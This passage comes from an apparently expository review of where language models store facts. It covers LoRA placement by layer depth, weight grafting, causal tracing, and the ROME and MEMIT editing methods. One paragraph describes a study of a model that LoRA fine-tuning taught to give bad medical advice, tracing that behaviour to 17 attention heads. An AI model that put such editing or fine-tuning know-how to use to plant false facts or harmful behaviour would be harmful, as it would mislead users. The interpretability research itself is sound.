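| | Early, rank 32 | 35.3% | 18.9% |
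| | Late, rank 32 | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| Smaller all-layer adapter | All layers, rank 2 | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| | Early, rank 8 | 35.2% | 16.4% |
| | Late, rank 8 | 50.9% | 65.1% |

Quadrupling the rank of the late adapter did not help, and cutting the all-layer adapter to a quarter of its size did little harm, so the windows evidently had enough parameters. The controls also count against the simplest explanation of the late advantage, that new facts belong in late layers. If they did, spreading the same number of parameters over the whole network shouldn't have raised acquisition from 51% to 87%.

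Late layers beat early layers on transfer in all five models tested. The lead was 7.8 points on Gemma-2-9B, 37.8 on Qwen2.5-14B, 39.8 on Mistral-7B, 48.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 63.3 on OLMo-2-7B. If early and late layers were equally good, late layers would win in all five models by chance only one time in 32. However, the researchers used an amount of training data that suited Llama and did not adjust it for the other models.

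They also measured how much depth preferences depend on the model and on the kind of learning. For each combination of model, kind of learning and random seed, they subtracted the all-layer score from each window's score. Differences between models explained 34.2% of the variation in the resulting profiles, and those between the five kinds of learning explained 25.0%. The remaining 40.8% came from interactions between the two and from differences between seeds. These shares cover all five kinds of learning, so they don't show how much models differ on facts alone. But they make it risky to generalize from one model about where transformers learn facts.

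### Early layers ahead on phone numbers and false statements

Back and colleagues put adapters in either the first 16 or the last 16 layers of the same 32-layer model and trained them on the phone book and CounterFact, as in their comparison of attention and MLP adapters. The two halves have identical shapes, so adapters of equal rank had equal numbers of parameters.

The early adapters generally did better, and the late adapters' recall began to fall with less material. On CounterFact, the early adapters occasionally beat even the adapters that covered all layers. Their advantage was less clear on the phone book. Back and colleagues write that early and late adapters can look similar there at low ranks, but also that early adapters have a more consistent advantage in those low-rank runs. They plot the results without stating the size of the gap, and some low-rank adapters trained unreliably,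 which adds to the uncertainty.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways, and nobody appears to have changed one of them at a time on the same facts.

| Difference | Study with early layers ahead | Study with late layers ahead | Tested as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of window | 16 layers | 8 layers | Only on another task |
| Test questions | Trained question (phone book) or a comparison of two answers (CounterFact) | New wordings of the question | No |
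| Type of content | Phone numbers and relations | Relations | Partly: early layers ahead on both |
| Prior knowledge | New facts and overwritten facts | New facts | Partly: early layers ahead on both |
| Amount of training | 12,000 examples per run | 8 different examples for each of 25 facts | Only for adapters in all layers |

Neither the type of content nor the model's prior knowledge is likely to be the whole explanation. The facts about Norvessa are relations that are new to the model. CounterFact also consists of relations, and the phone book is also new to the model, but early adapters did better on both datasets. Neither dataset has both properties, however, so the combination could still matter.

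Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) provide the best evidence on window width in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. They trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. LoRA adapters on successive quarters of the network changed accuracy by +9.0, +9.4, +4.9 and −3.1 percentage points. Adapters on the first and second halves raised it by 11.1 and 6.1 points. Using halves instead of quarters therefore cut the early layers' lead over the late layers from about 12 points to 5. The prompt contained the necessary paragraphs, so the experiment provides little evidence about storing new facts.

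Width could still matter because it affects which layers each window covers. Three windows of eight layers leave a quarter of Llama's layers untested. Two halves cover every layer but divide the middle layers between them. Causal tracing has linked facts learned in pretraining to middle-layer MLPs, so where the split falls could affect which half does better.

The difference in test questions could plausibly explain why the results conflict, but nobody has checked. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's results, late adapters lead by more than twice as much on transfer as on acquisition. The phone-book test repeats the trained question, so it doesn't measure transfer. Perhaps early adapters are good at memorizing a particular question, while late adapters handle new wordings better. Testing the phone-book adapters on reworded questions would show whether this is true.

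The amount of training could have an especially large effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati used eight examples per fact, the smallest number at which the all-layer adapter came close to its best results. With eight examples it reached 89.6% acquisition, but with six it reached only 51.7%. An adapter that learns only slightly more slowly could therefore score far lower. The late adapter's 52.1% with eight examples is almost the same as the all-layer adapter's score with six. The researchers did not compare the windows again with more examples, so the early adapters might have caught up.

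Slow learning would explain why early adapters did worse on 25 facts, but not why they did better on longer lists. Perhaps late adapters learn a few facts quickly and early adapters can hold more. That would fit both results, including the earlier drop in late adapters' recall on long lists. Testing this would require training the same two windows on short and long lists, with several amounts of training for each.

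Another possibility is that early layers may be enough when later layers can already produce the answer. In the benchmark's word-meaning task, Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama that an invented word such as "daxel" means "bird". Early adapters reached 97.2% acquisition and late ones 76.3%. A word meaning is also an arbitrary link between a new name and an answer, but the answer is a word the model has already learned. Many CounterFact answers are familiar too, while "Lumo" is not. Phone numbers fit this explanation less well because each is a new sequence of digits. The word-meaning result also varied by model, with late adapters 47.7 points ahead on Qwen2.5-14B.

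### The best layer depends on the editing method

A preference for early or late layers could also come from the method used to change the weights. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) compared methods on Pythia-31m, a six-block transformer they had trained on 720,000 generated facts, with six relations for each of 120,000 made-up subjects. The model recalled about 95% of these facts. Subjects, relations and objects had separate sets of tokens, so overlapping words couldn't confuse the results.

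They then changed one or ten facts and checked whether the model retained the others. With full fine-tuning, they tried every subset of the six blocks, training only the attention layers, only the MLPs, or both.

Training either the attention layer or the MLP of a single block was enough to make the edits. The choice of block mattered more for preserving the facts that should have stayed the same. With ten edits, training the first MLP, the last MLP or the last attention layer preserved the most of these facts.

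LoRA was more limited. Adapters in one block could make the change at rank 64 or above, but at rank 32 they were generally needed in several blocks. For these small edits, attention adapters tended to preserve more of the other facts than equally successful MLP adapters.

ROME, which makes a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, was much more sensitive to depth and worked well only when it edited the first block.

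The researchers also tested whether activation patching could identify the best block in advance. They ran the model on one fact and recorded its activations, then ran it on a fact with a different answer. During the second run, they replaced the activations at one point with the recorded ones and measured how far the scores moved toward the first answer. Among the MLPs patched at the subject's position, the one in the first block had the largest effect. The first block was also the best one for ROME, but not for fine-tuning, which often preserved other facts best when it changed the last block.

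The editing methods were applied to the same model with the same facts, so storage location cannot explain why the best depth varied between methods. That depth must depend partly on how each method changes the weights. A six-block model trained close to its capacity may differ from Llama-3.1-8B in other ways, but in both models the best depth for an edit does not by itself show where a fact is stored.

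The weight changes also show that the same edit can be made in many ways. When Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned all six blocks on a single fact, fewer than 40 of the 256 possible directions accounted for 95% of each matrix's change. The changes from ten edits used many more directions. Training fewer blocks reduced the number of directions by up to a factor of ten, and the edits still succeeded.

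Edits that look equally successful can affect related answers differently. In another version of the data, the answer for one relation always determined the answer for a second relation. The researchers trained the model to change only the first answer, then checked whether the second changed to match. The second answer was less likely to match when training included the first block's attention layer or the last block's MLP. An edit in the last MLP might change the answer to one question after the model has retrieved the old fact, leaving that fact available for other questions.

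### When an adapter comes too late

Depth also matters in tasks where the adapter does not have to store facts. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) trained LoRA adapters in one layer of Llama2-7B at a time on mathematics problems. Adapters in later layers improved mathematics scores more and did less damage to scores on general questions. The researchers take this as support for the idea that early layers hold general knowledge. But a change in an early layer also affects every later layer, so it could do more damage wherever the knowledge is stored.

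Jin and colleagues provide the clearest example of a depth limit that has nothing to do with storage. Their main task is to follow a chain of assignments such as

K = apple
B = K
D = B
print(D)

The answer is "apple". Each prompt contains the information needed to find the answer. It mixes two or more chains with randomly chosen names and values, so an adapter can't learn the answer in advance.

They trained a rank-8 adapter at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. This adapter acts on the residual stream instead of a weight matrix. If h is the vector that enters the layer, the adapter replaces it with

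sh + BAh

where s is a trained number that stayed very close to 1. The adapter has 65,537 parameters and treats each position separately, so all communication between positions still goes through the frozen attention layers. At layer 14 (counting from zero), it raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

To find where this stops working, the researchers trained adapters at different layers with the same rank, data and optimizer settings. They measured reach, the longest chain the model follows with at least 80% accuracy. Moving the adapter from layer 20 to layer 21 cut reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2. With another random seed, reach fell from 21.8 to 6.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, reach fell from 16.6 lines at layer 13 to 2.9 at layer 15.

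Ordinary LoRA on the weight matrices has a similar limit. On 24-line chains, rank-8 adapters on all seven matrices of one Qwen layer reached 90% accuracy at layer 14 but 52.5% at layer 26, about the same as choosing between the two chains at random.

The limit comes from how the model follows a chain. Jin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to test whether each line carried information about which chain it belonged to. In the original Qwen model, this information never got past line 4. With the adapter at layer 14, frozen attention heads passed it from line to line, and it reached line 5 by the output of layer 16 and line 16 by the output of layer 22.

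Blocking attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to reduced accuracy to about chance on chains of six to twelve lines. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher. The adapter therefore has to act early enough for the middle layers to follow the chain. An adapter at layer 21 is too late to start this process, though layer 21 can continue it if an earlier adapter has started it.

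Ouro-1.4B gives a more direct test because it runs the same 24 layers several times. When the adapter acted only during the last of four passes, reach was 21.6 lines with the adapter at layer 6 but 2.6 lines with it at layer 20, almost the same as the original model's 2.5. When the layer-20 adapter acted in every pass, reach rose to at least 24 lines, because the middle layers ran again after each of its first three changes.

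The number of remaining layers does not explain the limit. In Ouro-2.6B, which has 48 layers per pass, an adapter at layer 24 in the last pass still had half of that pass ahead of it, but it reached only 4.7 lines, compared with 9.6 for an adapter at layer 12. By layer 24, the useful middle layers had already completed most of their computation.

Early adapters could do better on facts because of a similar limit, even if early layers are not a better place to store them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the limit for chains falls just before the boundary between the halves that Back and colleagues compared. If recalling a fact requires later attention layers to move information from the subject to the end of the prompt, an early adapter can change that information before it moves, while a late adapter may have to change the answer at the last position.

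Early placement can't be a strict requirement for facts, because Ramnauth and Scassellati's late adapters did better than their early ones. The depth limit also varies by task. On MuSiQue, an adapter at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B still raised accuracy by 10.1 points, although it was past the limit for chains. Changing only an adapter's depth can't show which route a fact takes, because the adapter acts at both the subject and the last position.

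## Where a model reads out facts learned in fine-tuning

An ordinary adapter acts at every token of a prompt. Running the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the rest can show whether a fact enters the computation at the subject's name or at the last word. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, an earlier version of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did this with facts about invented films. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, without LoRA, so they did not restrict in advance which matrices could hold the facts.

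### How weight grafting works

Dynamic weight grafting needs a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy of it. The experimenter picks some matrices and some token positions. At those positions the model uses the fine-tuned version of the chosen matrices, and everywhere else it uses the pretrained weights. For matrix c at position t,

W_c(t) = fine-tuned W_c if γ_c(t) = 1, or pretrained W_c if γ_c(t) = 0

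and the experimenter sets each γ_c(t) to 0 or 1.

To test the fine-tuned weights at only the last word of the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", the experimenter first runs the pretrained weights on the other six words and saves each word's keys and values at every layer. The fine-tuned weights then process "with". Its query comes from the fine-tuned W_Q, but the keys and values it reads from "Keanu" and "Reeves" come from the pretrained weights. If the right co-star now scores highly, the fine-tuned weights at "with" were enough to supply the name.

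Grafting the fine-tuned weights only at "Keanu Reeves" means that the model processes the later words with pretrained weights, but attends to keys and values that the fine-tuned weights produced at the name. Nief and colleagues used the fine-tuned token embeddings at grafted positions, so any change to an actor's embedding is part of the graft.

Activation patching replaces the vectors a model has computed rather than the weights that compute them. Iofinova and Alistarh used it to look for the best block to edit. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, attention in layer 10 adds 4 to the co-star's score at the last word and the MLP in layer 15 adds 3, while neither adds anything in the pretrained model. Copying the whole residual stream after layer 15 from the fine-tuned run into the pretrained run raises the score by 7, including the 4 from layer 10. Grafting only the layer-15 MLP keeps the pretrained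 stream and runs the new weights on it. The score then rises by 3 if that MLP can produce the name from the pretrained stream, and by 0 if it works only with what layer 10 added.

Patching the output of a single component avoids overwriting the stream, but that output still depends on the input the component received in the other run. Suppose training changed only layer 10, and the layer-15 MLP adds its 3 points because its input from layer 10 has changed. Patching in the MLP's output still adds 3 points, but grafting its weights adds nothing because the two models have the same weights there. Patching a component's output therefore measures mediation, while grafting measures the effect of the change to its weights.

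Grafting has its own weakness, because the two sets of weights have to work together. Nief and colleagues found that a mixed model sometimes puts most of its probability on punctuation or common words such as "the". They suspect that the blend of features makes the model uncertain, so it predicts words that are frequent in any text.

The same test would be easy to run on a LoRA adapter, since grafting would only require leaving the side path on at some tokens and switching it off at others. Running it on the early and late adapters that gave conflicting results on Llama-3.1-8B would show whether the early ones have their effect at the subject's name.

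### The invented films

Nief and colleagues built three datasets of 1,000 film records each. One has invented films with real actors, another has invented films with invented actors, and the third has real films with the casts shuffled, so that training has to overwrite what the model already knows. Each record gives a film's title, two actors, release year, genre, setting, main character and box-office earnings. They put every record into five article-style templates and five shorter ones, some of them questions and answers, which gave just under 10,000 training examples per dataset.

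They fine-tuned GPT2-XL (48 layers), Pythia-2.8B (32 layers), Gemma-1.1-2B (18 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). In the main test prompt, they give one actor and ask for the co-star without naming the film, as in the Keanu Reeves example.

An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this top-5 measure because the model may reasonably continue with something other than a name, and because one name can start with different tokens.

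### Enrichment and recall

The main results come from swapping all the weights at a position or none of them:

| Fine-tuned weights at | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every position | 100% in Gemma |
| Actor's name and last word | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| Last word only | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia |
| Actor's name only | 28% in GPT2-XL |
| Everything except the name and the last word | Near zero in all four |
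| Everything except the last word | Near zero, except in GPT2-XL |
| Everything except the name | Higher than with the last word only, except in Gemma |

Nief and colleagues use the term "enrichment" for the route through the actor's name. The fine-tuned weights add information about the actor's films while processing the name, and pretrained weights at the last word can then pick it out. The name comes first in this prompt, so enrichment has to add the information before the words that ask for a co-star.

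In the other route, which they call recall, pretrained weights process the name, so the representation at "Keanu Reeves" doesn't reflect the new film. The fine-tuned weights at the last word produce the co-star's name from this ordinary representation of the actor.

Recall alone was enough for about half of Gemma's facts (53%), although the fully fine-tuned model got all of them right. Most of the remaining facts also needed the fine-tuned weights at the name. GPT2-XL relied more on enrichment. It was the only model that scored noticeably above zero with pretrained weights at the last word and fine-tuned weights everywhere else.

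The fifth row of the table shows that the model needs at least one of the two routes. When the name and the last word had pretrained weights, fine-tuned weights at all the other positions hardly helped. In the last row, though, fine-tuned weights at words such as "starred" and "movie" added a good deal to what the last word could do alone in GPT2-XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues think these positions may also extract information about the fact and pass it to the last word, but they did not follow this up.

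The top-5 measure is lenient, which matters most for recall alone. Nief and colleagues print the most likely tokens for five randomly chosen Gemma examples with fine-tuned weights only at the last word. The right name is in the top five in four of them but comes first in only one. In one of those four, the target "Uta" has a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90.1%. The top-5 percentages for recall alone therefore show that information about the fact is reaching the output, but they overstate how often the model would give the right answer.

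The pattern held up under several changes. The last position also mattered in a second prompt, which ends in "An actor named", so the result doesn't seem to depend on ending with a preposition that belongs to the relation, as the main prompt does. Results were similar for invented actors and for shuffled casts of real films. With a learning rate ten times lower and 10,000 unrelated examples mixed into the training data, the two positions together still worked, but each route alone was weaker.

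To check the results on more natural text, the researchers trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. Together, the name and the last word again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while each route alone was again weaker than with the template data. So the finding that both positions are needed seems to hold more generally than the finding that either can work alone.

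### Separating the fact from the form of the question

Fine-tuning on film records teaches a model who starred with whom, and also that a sentence like "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" should continue with another actor's name. If grafting weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one succeeds, those weights could be supplying either the facts or the sentence pattern.

Nief and colleagues separated the two by comparing models that had both learned the form of the question. Their first comparison uses the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A starred in a movie with B" to fail when the prompt starts with B. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. Grafting weights from the second model into the first at the last word shows which matrices supply the missing direction.

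The grafting experiments used Gemma and Llama, where recall is strong. Grafting only W_O and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the MLPs, so W_Q, W_K and W_V at the last word added little. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Grafting the MLPs without W_O reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Within the MLP, grafting either the up matrix or the down matrix along with W_O recovered part of the performance, but recall was good only with both.

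This comparison may not isolate the graft's effect. The model trained on one order was still trained on examples that include both actors in each pair, so its weights may already contain part of the link that the graft seems to supply.

A second experiment combines three models. The pretrained model has no information about the films. The task model was trained on film records with actors and pairings that differ from those in the test, so it can handle the form of the question but lacks the answers. The relation model was trained on the facts in the test. At the last word, in the second half of the layers, the researchers took W_Q, W_K and W_V from the task model, and W_O and the MLPs from the relation model. At the actor's name, every part they grafted came from the task model.

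With the task model's W_Q, W_K and W_V at the name, top-5 accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Using the task model's MLPs there barely improved accuracy over grafting only at the last word. The task model never saw the tested pairings, so the information that distinguishes them must have come from the relation model's W_O and MLPs. The task model's attention weights presumably made the actor's identity easier to find and move.

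Nief and colleagues therefore describe recall as task-specific attention followed by entity-specific extraction in the MLPs of the final layers.

### Query-key and value-output matrices

These results fit the idea that query-key matrices route information, at least for recall in Gemma and Llama. Replacing the fine-tuned W_Q at the last word with one that had not been trained on the tested facts left much of the recall intact, so that part of recall did not depend on W_Q learning to attend differently for each actor. W_O, from the value-output pair, was essential. It transforms the information that attention carries from the actor's name, and Nief and colleagues suggest that the resulting vector triggers the right response in the late MLPs.

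The experiments provide much less evidence about W_V, because W_O acts at the attending word and W_V acts at the word it attends to. A graft at "with" therefore includes the W_O that handles information from "Reeves", but not the W_V that produced it. The fine-tuned W_V at "with" changes only that word's own value. The same limit applies to W_K, which also acts at the attended word.

So recall can work even when W_V has not learned the fact, but W_V could still contribute to enrichment, where the fine-tuned weights do process the actor's name. The component experiments tested components separately only for the recall route. Enrichment could come from MLPs that add information about the co-star to the residual stream, from W_V, from the embeddings, or from a mix of these.

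People often put LoRA adapters only on W_Q and W_V, which leaves W_O and the MLPs frozen. In Gemma and Llama, those frozen matrices carried the fact-specific part of recall, so such an adapter would have to install a fact another way, perhaps by changing the value vectors at the subject's name. Grafting could test whether adapters trained under that restriction do this.

### Attention adapters whose effects pass through MLPs

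Zuo and colleagues trained adapters on only W_Q, W_K and W_V in Qwen2.5-0.5B, leaving W_O and the MLPs frozen, yet MLP blocks mediated 58.4% of the measured effect. Because the MLP weights were identical in both models, copying them from the adapted model into the original would have changed nothing.

Zuo and colleagues also report the MLP share for the model without any adapter, next to the results of the experiment in which they replaced one block's output with a recording from an adapter-free run:

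| Training data | MLP share with rank-8 adapters | MLP share without adapters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% | 4.3 points |
| Programming | 63.8% | 60.0% | 3.8 points |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% | 6.3 points |

MLPs already account for well over half of the effect in models without adapters. Adapters raise that share by about 4 to 6 points, and the 95% intervals for all three differences exclude zero. These differences need careful interpretation because the figures for models without adapters presumably come from a different kind of intervention. In those models, replacing a block's output with an adapter-free recording would change nothing.

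The layers that contribute most to the model's predictions after training are largely the ones that contributed most before it. Zuo and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by how much the original model's predictions changed when they set a block's output to zero, and again by their contribution in the adapted model. The rank correlation was 0.63 for this adapter and reached 0.89 for adapters on W_Q and W_V alone.

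Switching off one projection's adapters at a time tests the changed weights more directly. W_V accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and W_Q and W_K for about 27% each. The adapters on W_K and W_V have the same number of parameters in this model, so size does not explain the difference between them. But W_Q and W_K together account for slightly more than half of the effect, which is evidence against the idea that only W_V learned anything useful. The training data were instructions, code and dialogue, where learning what to attend to may matter more than for a list of facts.

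### MLP edits whose effects pass through attention

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, studied the reverse case, in which the edit changes only MLP weights. They compared four ways of making GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B give a new answer. ROME edits one MLP matrix, MEMIT spreads an edit over several MLP layers, and the third method fine-tunes one MLP layer. The fourth, in-context editing, changes no weights and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples.

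| Method | Edited MLP layers in GPT2-XL (0–47) | Edited MLP layers in LLaMA2-7B (0–31) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17 | 5 |
| MEMIT | 13–17 | 4–8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 21 |
| In-context editing | None | None |

After each edit, they measured how much every attention and MLP block contributed to the new answer at the last token. If h is the residual stream before a block and c is the block's output, its contribution to the answer y is

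log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They computed these probabilities by passing the unfinished stream through the model's final normalization and output matrix. For example, if a block's output raises the probability of "Rome" from 1% to 20%, its contribution is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. They then subtracted the same block's contribution in the unedited model and averaged the differences over about 50 successful edits for each method.

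Attention in the middle and later layers produced most of the shift toward the new answer in both GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B, with all four methods. Attention and MLPs together suppressed the old answer, mainly in the middle layers. MLPs did little to promote the new answer in GPT2-XL but promoted it modestly in LLaMA2-7B.

The edits did not change the attention layers, although these scores alone might suggest that they did. The enrichment route offers a simple explanation. An edited MLP can change what the model adds at the subject's name, and later attention layers then carry the result to the last token. Cao and colleagues measured contributions only at the last token, so the scores reflect the attention layers that deliver the new answer there and do not directly count an MLP that acted at the subject's name, even if it holds the whole edit.

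In-context editing produces a similar pattern of scores, although it changes no weights. Attention can copy the new answer directly from the prompt, so the same late attention layers can deliver an answer that came from an edited MLP or from a sentence the user typed.

The difference between the two models also fits what Nief and colleagues found, though they used a different Llama model. Recall at the last word was weak in GPT2-XL and strong in Llama-3.2-1B. After an edit, the MLPs contributed little at that position in GPT2-XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2-7B. The two studies also divide the model differently. An attention block's output has already passed through W_O, so part of what Cao and colleagues attribute to attention could be the same step that Nief and colleagues found in W_O.

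The contribution scores are observational, but Cao and colleagues also intervened on unedited models. For each of 120 CounterFact edits, they learned a mapping from activations that go with the old answer to activations that go with the new one, and applied it while the model ran. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL, the model gave the new answer 98% of the time when they changed attention outputs and 3% of the time when they changed MLP outputs. In layers 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 94% and 0%.

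Depth also mattered, since changing attention outputs in layers 0 to 25 of GPT2-XL succeeded only 18% of the time. So attention outputs in the middle and later layers are a good place to change an answer, even though ROME and MEMIT can install the same kind of answer by changing MLP weights in much earlier layers of LLaMA2-7B.

### The most modified units and the most influential ones

A small exploratory analysis from 2026 suggests that the parts of a model an adapter changed most may not be the best places to look for what it learned. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that LoRA training had taught to give bad medical advice and divided it into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers). The researcher ranked the units by how much the adapter had changed them, then tested the top 200 by copying in each unit's activations from the original model and measuring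 how far the answers moved back toward safe advice.

The units with the largest weight changes did not have the largest effects, and the rank correlation between weight change and effect was −0.17. The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. Restoring the original activations in those heads made 27 of 36 answers safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the original.

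The correlation deserves little weight. Testing only the 200 most modified units narrows the range of the comparison, which tends to weaken any correlation. The description of the adapter also doesn't fit the procedure. An adapter on W_down alone, as described, would leave every attention head's weights unchanged and keep the heads out of the top 200. The analysis used one training run and concerns a style of advice rather than individual facts.

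We should still expect this kind of mismatch when the test replaces activations. A head in layer 15 receives input already altered by the adapter's changes to earlier layers, so its output can differ greatly from the original even if its own weights barely changed. Restoring the 17 heads' original weights, while leaving their inputs alone, would show how much of the bad advice came from changes to the heads' own weights.

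## Tracing and editing facts learned in pretraining

Placement experiments use facts that the experimenter has just taught the model. To locate a fact learned in pretraining, researchers either alter the model's activations while it answers or edit the weights they suspect store the fact. The hypothesis that MLP layers store facts comes mostly from this work, which also provides the best evidence that attention stores some of them.

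### Where the MLP hypothesis came from

The hypothesis builds on the key-value view of MLPs in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used gradients to look for the hidden units most important to individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They called these units knowledge neurons, and edited a fact by writing the new object's embedding into the matching rows of the MLP matrix.

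Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the hypothesis more specific in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall a subject's properties while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

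"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" studied where GPT models store facts using causal tracing, which changes activations, and ROME, which changes weights. The paper also tested the knowledge-neuron method on GPT2-XL, where it barely worked. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the original object in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

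### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT2-XL completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the activations at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
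3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, but puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The effect of the restored vector is the probability it recovers:

P(Seattle, one vector restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT2-XL knew, using ten noise samples per fact. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, leaving about 18.6 percentage points to recover.

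| Restored from the clean run | Points recovered |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at the subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs at the subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs at the subject's last token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs at the prompt's last word, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring one vector in the residual stream at the end of the subject's name recovered nearly half of the loss. Restoring a single MLP or attention output usually did almost nothing, so the other three rows each cover ten consecutive layers. The 6.6 points are therefore evidence about a wide range of MLP layers, not any particular one.

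A vector in the residual stream includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so restoring it can't show whether attention or MLP layers matter next. Meng and colleagues therefore restored a vector while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had hardly any effect, so the clean information about the subject helped only if later MLPs could process it. Restoring it at higher layers still worked. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference.

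The averages hide some exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive lookup happened at "Windows", which is enough to identify Microsoft as the maker.

Causal tracing never changes or compares weights, so it measures which activations mediate a prediction. It also adds noise only to the subject, which makes it better suited to finding components that handle information about the subject than to finding those that interpret the relation.

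### How ROME writes one fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests the hypothesis by changing the weight matrix W_down in one MLP layer, which the experimenter chooses in advance. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that the default layer in GPT-J is based on averaged tracing results.

To edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes a key, k, for the tower. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in the tower's name, and averages the activations that enter W_down at the last token of the name. It then uses gradient descent to find v, an MLP output at that token that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were before the edit, to preserve its knowledge of what the tower is.

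The plain rank-one write would now change the output for every other key in proportion to its overlap with k. ROME reduces this damage with statistics from ordinary text. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys sampled from Wikipedia. The update is

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If C is the identity matrix, this is the plain write. Otherwise, C⁻¹ turns the update away from the directions that ordinary text uses most. Of all updates that map k exactly to v, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys the least, as measured by total squared error.

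In the earlier example, the tower's key was (1, 0) and the Louvre's was (0.6, 0.8), and the plain write moved the Louvre to Rome as well. Suppose that C is ten times as large along the Louvre's key as at right angles to it, because many texts produce keys like the Louvre's. Then C⁻¹k is proportional to (0.676, −0.432). The Louvre's key now receives

0.06 / 0.676 ≈ 0.09

of the change, compared with 0.6 under the plain write. Its scores for Paris and Rome become about (9.1, 0.9) instead of (4, 6), so it stays in Paris. The protection depends on what is common in the sample. ROME does not check individual facts, and a subject whose key points in a rarely used direction gets much less protection.

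Meng and colleagues created CounterFact to test such edits. On GPT2-XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in 100.0% of cases with the original prompts and 96.4% with reworded prompts. The edited model was still right about neighboring subjects 75.4% of the time, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Fine-tuning one layer also scored 100.0% on the original prompts, but only 87.9% on reworded prompts and 40.4% on neighboring subjects.

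*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also tested ROME at every layer and at different tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and they generalized best at layer 18. The paper took this as confirmation of its tracing results, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* later found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares ROME with fine-tuning W_Q, W_K and W_V in layer 33 of GPT2-XL, where attention has a large effect at the end of the prompt. The attention-edited model repeated the new fact when given the original prompt, but usually failed on other wordings. When asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still called the tower a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome.

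This comparison is weak evidence about whether attention can store facts, because it covers one late layer, leaves out W_O and keeps every weight within 0.001 of its original value. Yang and colleagues later trained whole attention layers without those restrictions and installed nearly all of 1,000 edits.

### How MEMIT writes thousands

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the damage from successive edits accumulates. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits but was getting worse at 32. Their method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several MLP layers. In GPT-J they chose layers 3 to 8, where holding the MLPs at their corrupted values had reduced recovery the most.

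For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a change to the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 8, that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers one at a time, from layer 3 up to layer 8. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. If every edit produces its intended share, each layer contributes a sixth. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because the edit changes the inputs to the layers above.

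Within a layer, let K hold one key per fact as its columns, and let R hold the output still missing for each of those keys. The update is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

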